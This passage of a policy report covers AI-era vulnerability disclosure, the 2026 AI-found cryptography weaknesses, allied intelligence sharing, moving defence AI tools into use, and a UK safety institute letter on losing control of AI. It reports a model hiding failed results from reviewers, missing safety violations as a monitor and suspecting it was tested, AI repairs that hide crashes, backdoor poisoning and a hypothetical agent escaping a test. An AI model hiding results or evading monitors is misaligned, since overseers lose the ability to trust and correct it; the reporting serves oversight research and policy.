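| The team and its university | Can wait as long as they choose |
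| The model's developer | Can ask, but cannot insist unless the researchers have signed an agreement with it |
| The programme that paid for the work | Can hold the paper for as long as the contract allows |
| The NCSC | Can ask and advise |
| The government | Can use secrecy law if the team relied on classified information, or export law if the details are controlled technology |

The team should agree to a longer delay if somebody gives a specific reason and a date, such as a hospital supplier needing another month. An open-ended request is harder to justify. As a compromise, the team could publish the warning and the fix on time but hold back the working attack code.

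The right delay before publishing a vulnerability depends mostly on how long the repair will take. OpenAI could repair ChatGPT Agent within a day because it controlled the product. The developer of an open-weight model can release a corrected version but cannot change the copies that people have already downloaded. Some of those copies would still be vulnerable after a year, so waiting for every user to update would mean never publishing.

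### The cryptography findings of 2026

Cryptography uses mathematics to keep messages private and to prove who sent them, and a weakness in it can take years to repair. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) openly described two attacks researchers had found with the company's AI. One badly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other worked against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green noted in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that outsiders could easily verify the HAWK attack by running the code, which broke a weaker version of the scheme in a few hours.

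Anthropic and OpenAI then separately found weaknesses in cryptography that does protect the internet. On 2 December the NSA announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems in use, as PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026) reported. The NSA urged organisations that run national security systems to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers.

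The following day The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused cryptography research at the NSA's request. The companies' joint statement of 5 December neither announced nor denied a pause. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said they had promptly told the government about the weaknesses and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods, and that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the government's post-quantum standards.

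More details came out over the next three days. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, cited two anonymous sources who said that Google had paused too, and that the NSA was considering getting a first look at significant findings and requiring people in the AI industry to hold American clearances for sensitive cryptography work. VandeHei's *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026) also reported a request to pause, but found it unclear whether every company had complied. The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026) quoted the NSA as saying on 8 December that it was "not slowing down advances in technology". DiMolfetta's *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (2026) noted that the agency did not say whether it had asked for a pause. The NSA probably did make the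 request, since several news organisations reported it and nobody involved has specifically denied it, but it is less certain how much work stopped.

The legal basis for the proposed rules is also unclear. NSDD-189 concerns government-funded research, but the companies paid for this work themselves. The Congressional Research Service (2003) listed three kinds of federal control on privately generated research: secrecy orders on patents, the Atomic Energy Act and export rules. None of these is an obvious basis for stopping a company from studying mathematics, though export rules could limit which employees see the results. The companies may still comply without an order. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in the Reuters report that the government was right to decide who sees such work and when.

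Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, accepts in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that researchers should disclose carefully when a finding threatens systems in use, and she welcomes closer work with the security agencies. But she opposes slowing the research itself, because nobody can confine mathematics to one country or a few companies. She has a commercial interest, as co-founder of a firm that sells encryption products, but the facts of the case support her. If two companies could find weaknesses separately within months, a laboratory in another country probably could too.

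Her distinction is a weaker answer to the fear of theft. According to VandeHei, some intelligence officials worry that China could steal the companies' work. Research creates files that a spy can copy even if nobody publishes them, and a pause at least prevents new ones. But it also loses time. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic had lost nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Those estimates are of general ability, so they may not reflect the gap in code-breaking. Tighter security around the findings, which the companies say they have introduced, would reduce the risk of theft without delaying the research.

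### When secrecy works and when openness does

Secrecy is most useful when a weakness takes much longer to repair than to exploit. In 1974, for example, IBM researchers designing the cipher that became the American Data Encryption Standard discovered a powerful new method of attack. They strengthened their cipher against it and, after talking to the NSA, kept the method secret. Academics did not publish it until 1990. In the meantime, users of the standard had protection against an attack that could have broken other ciphers.

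The findings of 2026 meet the same condition. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, and many organisations will take longer. The public warning did not include a method, but it made Google and Mozilla speed up their moves, so defenders gained something from a partial disclosure. Defenders are unlikely to have sixteen years this time, because far more people, with much better tools, are now looking for the same weaknesses.

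Openness is most useful when a system's builders are wrong about it. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper Chip, which would encrypt messages but let officials recover the keys. The NSA had designed the chip's cipher in secret. Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T, found that the chip checked the key-recovery data with a code of only 16 bits. Such a code has only 65,536 possible values, so a computer could keep trying false data until the chip accepted some. A user would then have strong encryption that officials could not unlock. The government later dropped the scheme. *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026) uses this case to argue against the NSA's reported plans.

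Castro's other example, about trust, is a NIST standard for generating cryptographic keys that the NSA secretly influenced. NIST withdrew the algorithm after Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013. CAISI is part of NIST, so companies and foreign governments have reason to ask how independent its advice on AI security is. Publishing the tests behind that advice would help answer them.

These cases suggest that an AI security programme should publish its methods, negative results and any flaws that users can fix, and temporarily withhold working attacks on systems that users cannot fix quickly. The government should name the person who decides when a secret has served its purpose. Otherwise the information may stay secret because nobody has a reason to release it.

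### Sharing with allies

The NSA's reported plans could also affect America's closest partners. One of Reuters' sources said that some non-American cryptographers could have their own work classified and then be forbidden to read it. A British researcher at an American company might be among them, even though Britain belongs to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance.

The Five Eyes partnership grew out of a signals intelligence agreement that Britain and the United States signed in 1946. Its members share far more with one another than with most other allies, but the country that supplied a piece of information normally decides who else may see it. If the NSA gave GCHQ a report on a poisoned model, GCHQ would need American permission before telling LASR's researchers in Belfast. American officials can also mark a document "NOFORN", which bars all foreign nationals from seeing it, including those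 from other Five Eyes countries.

Export law also limits what can be shared with foreign partners. Since September 2024 the United States has let approved organisations in Britain and Australia receive many defence technologies without individual licences, as part of the AUKUS security pact. The exemption still excludes some sensitive items, and it does not cover New Zealand, which belongs to Five Eyes but not to AUKUS.

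NATO has its own classification system, and members recognise one another's clearances for it. But a secret sent to the whole alliance reaches 32 governments, and a leak from any of them could expose the source. Members therefore have good reason to share conclusions but withhold the evidence. The Five Eyes do the same in public warnings. In June 2026 they warned that AI-powered attacks on advanced systems could be months away, but named no AI company, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*.

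Research tools are easier to share than intelligence. Britain could give its allies a backdoor detector, with its error rates, without revealing which hostile state had prompted the work or which models that state had tampered with. An ally could then scan its own systems but would not know how likely it was to be a target. LASR could speed up such exchanges by agreeing at the start of each project which results it may release and to whom. If it waited until the end, it might need permission from every government whose information had gone into the work.

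## Getting results into defence and intelligence use

A British ministry or an ally that receives a backdoor detector still has to make the detector work on its own systems. Defence officials call the move from research into use "transition". It can cost several times as much as the research, and many sound results never complete it.

### From a finished project to a working tool

Suppose a university team has built a detector that finds backdoors in models trained on public network traffic, and the defence ministry wants to use it to scan its own intrusion detector. The team first needs a particular unit whose head agrees to run the tool. An agreement with the ministry as a whole isn't enough, because nobody in it would have to answer the team's questions or find time to use the tool. The two sides can write their promises into a transition agreement. The Government Accountability Office,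 which audits the US government for Congress, listed questions for such agreements in a 2006 report (GAO). The ministry's agreement should at least settle how many false alarms the unit can tolerate and who pays once the research contract ends.

The unit then needs a budget. Research money normally stops with the final report, and the unit may have fixed its spending plans a year or two earlier. If the research cost £200,000, the unit might need two engineers for a year to rewrite the code (£240,000), testing (£100,000) and one engineer to maintain the tool for five years (£600,000). That comes to £940,000, nearly five times the cost of the research.

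Next, the engineers test the detector on the unit's own systems. Its error rate may rise because military traffic differs from public data. Even in the laboratory, TrojAI's detectors did worst on network traffic. The tests may also uncover practical problems, such as a secure network that lacks the processors the detector needs.

A security official must then approve the detector, which American agencies call granting an "authority to operate". The detector would have access to the ministry's models, and it probably relies on dozens of free code libraries, any of which an attacker might have altered. Approval can take months, so before writing the final version, the team should ask the official what evidence they want.

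Somebody also has to maintain the detector, which will need new tests whenever the supplier retrains its model or researchers discover another kind of backdoor. Tools that rely on a large language model also cost money to run. Lawrence reported that, for Project Griffin, the US Army wanted cyber defence agents that would not run up large bills for tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge.

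### The readiness scale and the gap in the middle

Officials use technology readiness levels, a nine-point scale that began at NASA, to describe how mature a technology is. The table applies the scale to the detector.

| Level | General meaning | The backdoor detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scientists observe a basic principle | Backdoors leave traces in a model's parameters |
| 2 | They propose a use for it | A program could scan models for the traces |
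| 3 | An experiment supports the idea | A script finds backdoors in a few small models |
| 4 | The parts work in a laboratory | The detector works on a varied set of test models |
| 5 | The parts work in realistic conditions | It works on models trained on realistic traffic |
| 6 | A prototype works in realistic conditions | A full prototype works on a copy of the ministry's network |
| 7 | A prototype works in the user's setting | Ministry staff try it on the real network |
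| 8 | The finished system passes its tests | The final version gets security approval |
| 9 | The system has proved itself in use | Staff routinely scan new models with it |

Academics can often publish at level 3 or 4 and then move on to another question. Purchasing officials usually want level 6 or 7 because they have to promise a delivery date. Many projects end in the gap between these levels, known as the "valley of death", because neither side regards the work there as its job. Defense One's *GAO* (2015) reported that some promising DARPA technologies ended up there because they were not mature enough for the Pentagon's buyers.

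The scale suits AI less well than aircraft parts, because an AI tool's level can fall. A scanner at level 8 might drop back to level 3 if the ministry replaced its intrusion detector with a much larger model of a different design. The scale also doesn't measure whether anybody wants the tool.

### What American auditors found

In *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (November 2015), GAO concluded that it could not give a reliable rate for how often DARPA's technology reached military users. DARPA had successfully completed 150 programmes in the financial years 2010 to 2014, but had defined and recorded transition inconsistently. Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2015) described a programme recorded as continuing to "follow-on development", which the auditors classed as a failure to transition because its funding had ended.

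The auditors then examined a random sample of ten programmes and identified four things that helped results reach users. The most important were demand from the armed forces or the market, and a link to a subject of lasting interest to DARPA. Both were usually visible when a programme began. Working closely with likely users also helped, as ExecutiveGov noted, and so did meeting clear technical goals. Ten programmes are too few to show how much each factor matters, but an agency can still look for demand before it funds a programme.

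GAO found that DARPA treated transition as a secondary priority and did not regularly examine it in programme reviews. GAO recommended that the reviews cover transition, that managers get more training in it, and that DARPA share more technical data from finished programmes. The Pentagon disagreed, and GAO eventually closed all three recommendations as "not implemented", though DARPA did move its transition staff into the director's office.

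DARPA's resistance has some justification. A manager who must name a customer at every review will favour modest improvements that customers already understand. Jason Matheny made a similar point at IARPA when he called a 70% uptake rate too high. But DARPA could ask about users at reviews without cancelling every project that lacks them, so GAO's first recommendation would have done it little harm.

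Other Pentagon programmes reported clearer figures. In 2013 GAO found that programmes set up to move technology from development into military use claimed an average success rate of over 70%. But about a quarter of the projects had gone to bodies such as test centres for further development, and the programmes mostly did not track what happened after the handover. The Rapid Innovation Program had a lower success rate. Nextgov's *Many Projects in Pentagon's Emerging Tech Program Still Stuck in Development* (2015) reported that 22 of 44 audited projects had transitioned, under a definition that included commercial sales.

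Reported rates of transition from research into use depend heavily on where the counting stops. Suppose 100 projects finish and 70 pass to another organisation, but 18 of those go to a test centre, so only 52 reach a user or a purchasing programme. If a third of those 52 fall out of use within two years, about 35 remain. An agency could truthfully report 70%, 52% or 35%, but only the last figure shows how many tools are still in use.

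### The British route

Britain has reorganised most of the bodies that bring defence research into use. In 2025 the Ministry of Defence put its digital arm, its main purchasing body and Dstl into a single group under a National Armaments Director, according to techUK's *2025 the year in defence*.

Dstl carries out and commissions the research. In July 2022 it and the Alan Turing Institute opened a centre, later renamed Defence AI Research (DARe), to study basic problems in defence AI, such as training models on little data and combining several sensors. Dstl's *Launching the AI Research Centre for Defence* (2022) promised at least five to eight new academic posts, with money from the ministry's chief scientific adviser. According to the Alan Turing Institute, DARe's call for experts on model vulnerabilities was also meant to start a "toolbox" of defensive techniques.

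In April 2026 the institute set up another defence centre, AI for Data-Driven Advantage (AIDA). A job advertisement from the Alan Turing Institute (2026) describes a mixture of research and advice for defence officials. It is unclear whether AIDA replaces DARe or works alongside it.

UK Defence Innovation (UKDI) pays for the next stage, in which companies and universities turn ideas into military products. It began in July 2025 with a protected budget of £400 million a year for all kinds of technology, according to techUK's *MOD launches UK Defence Innovation and StratCom renamed* (2025). It absorbed four older innovation bodies, including the Defence and Security Accelerator (DASA). DASA allowed a year for the merger in *A new era for defence innovation*, and by July 2026 UKDI was running competitions under its own name.

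The Defence AI Centre opened in 2022 to spread AI through the armed forces, with Dstl staff in its core team (Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre). By August 2026 the Ministry of Defence was calling it the "centre for AI delivery" (UK Ministry of Defence's *NAD Group appoints new Chief Digital and Information Officer*). One of its projects is a trial platform where suppliers run their models on defence tasks, which gives officials some evidence besides sales presentations before they buy (UK Ministry of Defence's *Launching the AI Model Arena*).

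The newer Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce is supposed to get AI into military commands quickly. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, announced it in June 2026. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce (TF RAID)* says it has £100 million and reports directly to the Chief of the Defence Staff, the head of the armed forces. That gives it better access to military users than a laboratory has. But company founders and investors told Coulter, of the technology news site Sifted, that the ministry's slow purchasing could undermine it. The ministry is also spending £100 million on Project FRONTIER AI, which is meant to provide a lasting route for software that helps commanders make decisions.

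In principle, researchers at Dstl could develop a backdoor detector, and a company could build a sturdier version with UKDI money. That version could then pass tests at the Defence AI Centre and reach a command through the taskforce. At each handover, new officials have to understand the tool and want it. A single armaments group should make some handovers easier, although the taskforce reports to a different chief. There are no public figures on how many AI projects get from research to use.

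Lending staff can help, because people know things that a final report leaves out. A university researcher who spent six months at Dstl could install the detector and find out why analysts were ignoring its warnings. The Defence AI Centre planned an engagement team that would include people on loan from companies, and the NCSC has borrowed industry staff, mostly part-time, since 2017. Dstl also pays for future recruits. With a research council, it funds doctoral training and work on AI for intelligence analysis, according to its *Partnering with the EPSRC funds vital defence research*. A researcher on loan may wait months for a clearance, however, and a company employee on loan could learn something that helps the company win a contract.

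### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

From the start of its AI Cyber Challenge, a prize competition that ran from 2023 to 2025, DARPA planned for the results to be widely used. Hospitals, banks and power companies depend on open-source software, much of it maintained by volunteers. DARPA and ARPA-H, the American agency for high-risk health research, wanted AI systems that could find and repair flaws in this software without human help.

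Forty-two teams entered. According to DARPA, their systems found 22 planted flaws and repaired 15 at the semifinal in August 2024, and also found a real flaw in the database software SQLite. Seven teams went on to the final. The prizes totalled $29.5 million: $1 million each for seven small companies at the start, $2 million for each finalist, and $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million for the top three. The finalists had to release their code to accept the money.

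*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of the final. The organisers copied real programs, such as the network analyser Wireshark, and planted flaws in them. They wrote most of the flaws from scratch so that language models could not recall them from training data. Each task covered either a whole program or only a recent change to it. Each system ran for about 143 hours with $85,000 of computing and $50,000 of model credits.

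A team could earn up to two points for an input that proved a flaw existed, six for repairing it, one for judging whether a security alert was genuine, and seven for correctly linking its findings about a flaw. A wrong link could lose the team as many points as a correct one earned. Late answers earned as little as half the points, and frequent errors reduced the score further. Repairs earned more than proofs because they solve the maintainers' problem.

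Most systems combined fuzzing with language models to find flaws. Fuzzing feeds a program huge numbers of slightly altered inputs until one makes it crash. It works poorly on software that accepts only carefully structured files, such as PDFs, because random changes usually break the structure. A language model can read the code, work out the required format and write a short script that produces a suitable file. Even when the file didn't cause a crash, it often gave the fuzzer a better starting point.

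To repair a flaw, a system gave a language model the crash report and surrounding code, and the model drafted a change. The system then rebuilt the program, retried the crashing input and usually ran the program's ordinary tests. If anything failed, the model could try again with the error message. The results below come from DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) and its semifinal announcement.

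| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Repaired | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |

DARPA first reported 70 planted flaws in the final, then corrected the number to 63, which raised the share found from 77% to 86%. The count of real flaws also varies. DARPA announced 18, with repairs for 11, while Zhang and colleagues count 25, with repairs for 12. Woeste reports in *Hack to the Future* that engineers later reproduced 27, but some of those were not security problems by the projects' own standards, and an existing tool had already found one of them.

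DARPA also gave an average cost of about $152 per task. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines a task as any successful submission, including a proof, a repair or a judgement on an alert, so this is not the cost of repairing a flaw. The seven systems spent $359,000 between them, or about $6,600 for each of the 54 repairs that DARPA counted, 43 of planted flaws and 11 of real ones. This measure is also imperfect, because seven systems were often working on the same flaw, and it leaves out the engineers' pay and the prizes. The cost may still be cheap for repairing a serious flaw in widely used software.

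Reliability largely decided the winner. Team Atlanta, whose leaders included researchers from Georgia Tech and Samsung, scored 392.8 points, against 219.4 for Trail of Bits and 210.7 for Theori. Both runners-up had systems that stopped working partway through. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary fuzzing could have exposed 34 of the 63 planted flaws, so a simple system that kept running would have done well. But the language models did help, because the finalists found 22 flaws that fuzzing missed.

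The quality of the repairs is more worrying. Zhang and colleagues gave the planted flaws to Claude Code, a general coding agent, and checked by hand the repairs that passed every automatic test. Of 53 such repairs, 20 were wrong. Some hid the crash without fixing its cause, for example by putting an arbitrary limit on an endless loop. Among the finalists, Team Atlanta's repairs were about 84% accurate, but two other teams' accuracy was under a third. A hospital should therefore have a programmer review an AI-written repair before installing it.

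### Who has used the tools since

All seven finalists released their code, but six months later others could hardly use it. Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *OSS-CRS* that the teams had built their systems for the competition's cloud service, which the organisers had shut down. The winning system needed more than 20 rented machines. Some teams had released versions that ran on a single computer, or instructions for running their systems on one, but nobody could easily combine one team's fuzzer with another's repair tool. Chin and colleagues, several of them from Team Atlanta, built a common framework to fix this. They moved the winning system onto it and found ten previously unknown bugs in eight projects.

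DARPA and ARPA-H had set aside another $1.4 million for finalists who used their systems on important real software. By March 2026 the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, and had earned $830,000, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The work has continued without that incentive. Woeste reports that one finalist, FuzzingBrain, has found 62 flaws in 26 projects. Maintainers have confirmed 43 of them and repaired 36, which is better evidence of usefulness than the number found. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, now hosts both FuzzingBrain and the common framework.

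### Frontier models in British government cyber defence

Governments also use AI companies' general models for this work. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes defenders using AI to search source code for flaws and sift large amounts of network data. Britain's Government Cyber Coordination Centre, which the NCSC set up with the former technology department, tested frontier models on the government's code.

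Staff from nine government organisations met weekly for a month, with help from AISI and the NCSC. They scanned code the government had already published because they could send it to AI companies with little extra security review. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes three approaches. One team passed each set of code through six AI stages, which were set up to challenge one another's conclusions, then checked the results by hand. Another ran traditional scanners first, then used models to work out whether an attacker could combine several small weaknesses. A third turned an audit of hundreds of services into reusable instructions for a model.

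The teams made 407 findings and spent £13,000 on tokens, or about £32 a finding. One flaw was in the automatic process that handled code changes for an important digital service. Anyone could hide commands in a comment on a proposed change, and the process would run them. An attacker might then have stolen the service's digital keys and tampered with its code. The departments fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaws.

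The Cabinet Office announced that, by 12 October 2026, two pilots had helped to find and fix more than a thousand potential vulnerabilities. The case study accounts for 407 findings, so roughly 600 or more must have come from elsewhere, but the announcement gives no breakdown.

The total of 407 is a poor measure of how much safer the government became. It mixes critical flaws with minor ones, and according to the case study, departments already knew about some of them and had other protections in place. The case study also does not report how many a traditional scanner would have caught at almost no cost. The £13,000 excludes the staff who checked the findings, who probably cost far more than the tokens. If ten people had each spent four days on the work at £500 a day, their time would have cost £20,000.

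Repairs can also cause damage. *Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities* (Starks, 2026) reports that American officials and lawmakers believe a rush to patch flaws discovered by AI helped cause major technology outages in November 2026. A simple count would record each of those patches as a success. The British centre could publish more useful figures, such as the number of serious flaws that were new to the department, the time taken to fix them and the number of repairs that caused faults.

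The pilots had named users, who could fix their own code through existing procedures. The centre plans to add departments and move on to unpublished code, which will be harder to approve because officials must decide what an AI company may see. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes AISI's two-week trial of frontier models on its own cloud systems.

### How transition fails

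Some tools work but find few users. Theori, which came third in DARPA's competition, told Cybersecurity Dive in May 2026 that it had agreements with fewer than five operators of critical infrastructure. Some operators did not understand how the system would work on their equipment, some thought their own staff were good enough, and others could not get permission. Trail of Bits did better with medical devices because it worked with the US health department, hospitals and their suppliers, but it had to build an entirely new system because the devices' software came without readable source code. A programme can discover such needs early by having a future user help write the first tests.

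Newer models can also make a result outdated before anyone adopts it. In December 2026 Kovacs reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest cyber range AISI had built. A defence ministry that had spent two years approving a tool built around a 2024 model would now have a poor one. Teams in the British pilots found that how they organised the work mattered more than which leading model they used. This suggests that an agency should own the tests and the surrounding software and make the model easy to replace, so that it loses less when a better one appears.

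An older tool may still be worth using if it is much cheaper. A Trail of Bits director warned that a company could spend $50,000 or more on tokens for a frontier model and find only trivial bugs. His firm promotes a rival tool, but an infrastructure company with little money would still have good reason to compare prices.

Contracts can leave a government dependent on the supplier of a research result. Under standard American defence rules, the government gets broad rights to software developed entirely at its expense, but narrower ones if the company paid for some of the work. The parties can negotiate other terms in agreements outside those rules. A right to use the code is of little use if the contract never required the company to deliver it. A ministry that received only the finished program, without the source code, could not repair it after the supplier closed or raised its price.

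DARPA made releasing the code a condition of its prizes, but much of that code was left without a working environment when the competition cloud shut down. An agency could guard against both unreleased and unusable code by withholding the final payment until a separate team had installed the tool from the delivered files, on a machine the supplier had never touched, and repeated the main tests.

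## Getting results into policy

Research can produce a tool that officials can install, or it can change what a government advises, requires or negotiates. In the second case, it is harder to tell how much difference the research made. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the UK government's founding document for AISI, promised both evidence for British and international policymaking and technical tools for regulators.

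### Six routes from finding to decision

A private briefing is the quickest route, because a minister can act the same day a researcher explains what a test found. It helps if someone works for both the research body and the minister. Jade Leung, whom The Star interviewed in May for *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), was both AISI's chief technology officer and an AI adviser to Keir Starmer, then prime minister.

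The other routes involve more people, so they take longer. The times in the table are rough estimates.

| Route | Who acts | Usual time | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private briefing | Researchers, then a minister or senior official | Hours to weeks | AISI's letter to Andy Burnham |
| Published advice | A department or the NCSC, then each organisation that reads it | Days to months | Ministers' letter to business leaders, April 2026 |
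| Technical guidance | Specialists at the NCSC or AISI, often with foreign agencies | Months | AISI's paper on gaps in testing, October 2026 |
| Standards | Committees of companies, officials and researchers, then national standards bodies | One to three years | The European standard on AI cyber security |
| Law | Ministers, Parliament, then regulators who settle the details | Two years or more | The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill |
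| International agreement | Governments | Months for a memorandum, a year or more for a large group | The planned G20 agreement on AI |

A finding can reach policymakers by several routes at once. In April 2026 AISI showed that Claude Mythos Preview could take over a simulated company network. The same month, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026) warned business leaders that new models could do hacking work that used to require rare expertise. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reported that the test had attracted interest from other governments, and that Britain would publish best practice on evaluating models in July. By late May, Britain and Australia had agreed that their institutes would track frontier AI together, according to ADS's *UK and Australia pact to address fast-moving AI security risks* (2026). Such memorandums are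 quick to agree because they commit two public bodies to cooperate and place no duties on companies.

### The letter of 29 November 2026

On Friday 27 November 2026, attackers hit the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and state pensions. On Saturday, Prime Minister Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. He received AISI's letter on Sunday. On Monday he read two passages from it to the Liaison Committee, the select committee chairs who question the prime minister, and his office published all four pages that afternoon. *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (Burnham, 2026) followed that evening.

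In the letter, de Zoete and Burnikell argued that AI companies are already using AI to build their next models and that this appears to be speeding up development. If AI eventually did all of this work without people, this would be "recursive self-improvement". They also wrote that there are "no known methods" for making a model consistently act as its developers intend. They stressed their uncertainty but concluded that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it.

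The evidence for the first point came largely from the companies. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at about twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. These figures show that the companies use AI heavily, but are weaker evidence of how much faster they are progressing. If OpenAI valued usage at the price customers pay, useless experiments would raise its figure as much as good ones. Anthropic's figure depends on what it counts as "leading" the work.

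AISI had measured how quickly AI's hacking skill was growing. Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, reports that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone had been doubling every eight months, but that by February 2026 the doubling time had fallen below five months. Over two years, task length would grow eightfold at the old rate and about 28-fold if it doubled every five months. AISI said the strongest models released since February were improving faster still, but a trend measured over a few months may not last.

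The evidence on control included a test of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Faisal reports that the model hid failed results from reviewers. When asked to review transcripts, it missed known safety violations in 19% of them, and in 51% when it could also see the chain of thought, a model's written reasoning. This is a bad sign for companies that hope to use AI to supervise AI. In 85% of runs, Astra also suspected it was being tested, so its behaviour in ordinary use might differ.

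These findings support the claim that control is already imperfect. The forecast that control will fall further behind is less certain, because it also depends on how much AI speeds up research. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on the same day as the letter, acknowledged that progress could slow down as well as speed up.

### What the letter changed

Much of what Burnham announced on 30 November was already under way. In the Liaison Committee's *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2026), he recalled promising in September to put AI at the top of Britain's agenda for its 2027 G20 presidency. Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, repeated this plan on 12 October and gave AISI a significant role in work on technical standards. That afternoon AISI published its first views on where testing needed to improve. Daws (2026), in *AISI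 outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, described them as technical guidance.

| Measure | First public sign | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| AI at the top of the G20 agenda | September 2026 | Earlier plan |
| AISI's work on international standards | 12 October 2026 | Earlier plan |
| Extra money for AI testing and cyber defence | October 2026 | The Budget |
| Investigation of the DWP attack and review of all departments' defences | 30 November 2026 | The attack |
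| Review of whether the cyber bill should cover government services | 30 November 2026 | Probably the attack |
| AI Cabinet Committee and four principles for a G20 agreement | 30 November 2026 | Talks with AISI, companies and other leaders |

Even in the last row, the letter itself probably had little influence, because one day is very short for designing a cabinet committee and an international proposal. Burnham told the MPs that he had taken "considerable advice" before speaking, and that his intervention came from talks with the AI companies, AISI and other leaders. The transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) also shows Liam Byrne, chair of the business committee, pointing out that the principles echoed his committee's report of 18 November. The letter most likely put into writing what AISI had already told Burnham privately, and gave him something to show the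 public.

The DWP attack made the warning seem more urgent. Burnham said the attack's speed and nature indicated that the attackers had used AI tools, but the investigation had barely begun. He also said that the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He gave no totals, so the numbers may have been small, and some of the increase could have come from victims becoming quicker to suspect AI. The letter was mainly about losing control of AI, which is a different problem from people using AI tools in attacks.

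The new cabinet committee, which Burnham chairs, could still help in practice by giving ministers somewhere to settle disagreements. His reorganisation in July divided AI, cyber security and investment among several departments.

The international part will take longest. Burnham wants a "Manchester Compact" based on human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers and the use of AI for good. The Prime Minister's Office promised that AISI would publish details of possible standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, which Faisal dates to 14 and 15 December. The leaders' summit under Britain's presidency is not until November 2027, and The Straits Times reports that Burnham accepted that the world could not wait that long. If the length of hacking tasks kept doubling every five months, it would grow about fivefold between the letter and the summit.

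### From research on attacks to a European standard

Research on attacks against AI took much longer to reach a formal standard. In December 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that tiny changes to a picture could make a neural network misidentify it. The NCSC published principles for the security of machine learning in August 2022. In November 2023 the NCSC and its American counterpart, CISA, issued guidelines on secure AI development, which agencies from 18 countries endorsed.

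The British technology department published a draft code of practice for comment in May 2024 and the final version, with 13 principles, in January 2025. ETSI, a European standards body whose members include companies, governments and universities, used the code as the basis for a technical specification in April 2025 and a full European standard, EN 304 223, in January 2026. The standard came about twelve years after Szegedy's paper, but only three and a half after the NCSC's first principles. Most of the delay came before officials started writing, when few organisations relied on neural networks for anything important.

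The documents mostly cite other guidance rather than the original experiments. The 2023 guidelines direct readers to sources such as ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI. The draft code listed existing guidance under its principles, including work by NIST, Microsoft, Google and the software security group OWASP. The department also commissioned research for the code, including a risk assessment by the accountancy firm Grant Thornton and a review of existing recommendations by Mindgard, an AI security company. The ETSI standard then built on the code. A funder that looked for its researchers' names in the standard would therefore miss much of their influence. When several guidance documents rely on the same weak source, readers can also mistake it for several independent sources.

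The code would give the defence ministry buying an intrusion detector better records of where the model and its data came from. Developers who follow it would also publish cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that change if somebody alters a file. The code is voluntary, but the ministry could make following it a condition of the supplier's contract.

Broad wording helps a document that is slow to update stay useful. Nine months after the code of practice came out, a study showed that about 250 poisoned documents could plant a backdoor in models of very different sizes. A rule that treated some small percentage of bad data as safe would have been wrong within the year, but advice to check where data comes from still applied.

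### AI incidents and the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The government announced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in July 2024 and introduced it in November 2025. The bill updates the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extends them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. The Prime Minister's Office says these organisations will have to report serious attacks within 24 hours and will face tougher fines.

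As first drafted, the bill was poorly suited to the incidents of July 2026. If an AI agent escaped from a company's test and broke into a hospital's systems, the hospital might have to report the attack, but the AI company would have no duty to do so unless it also ran a service the bill covered. The hospital might know only that somebody had used a stolen password, while the AI company would have the agent's logs and know whether other copies were still running.

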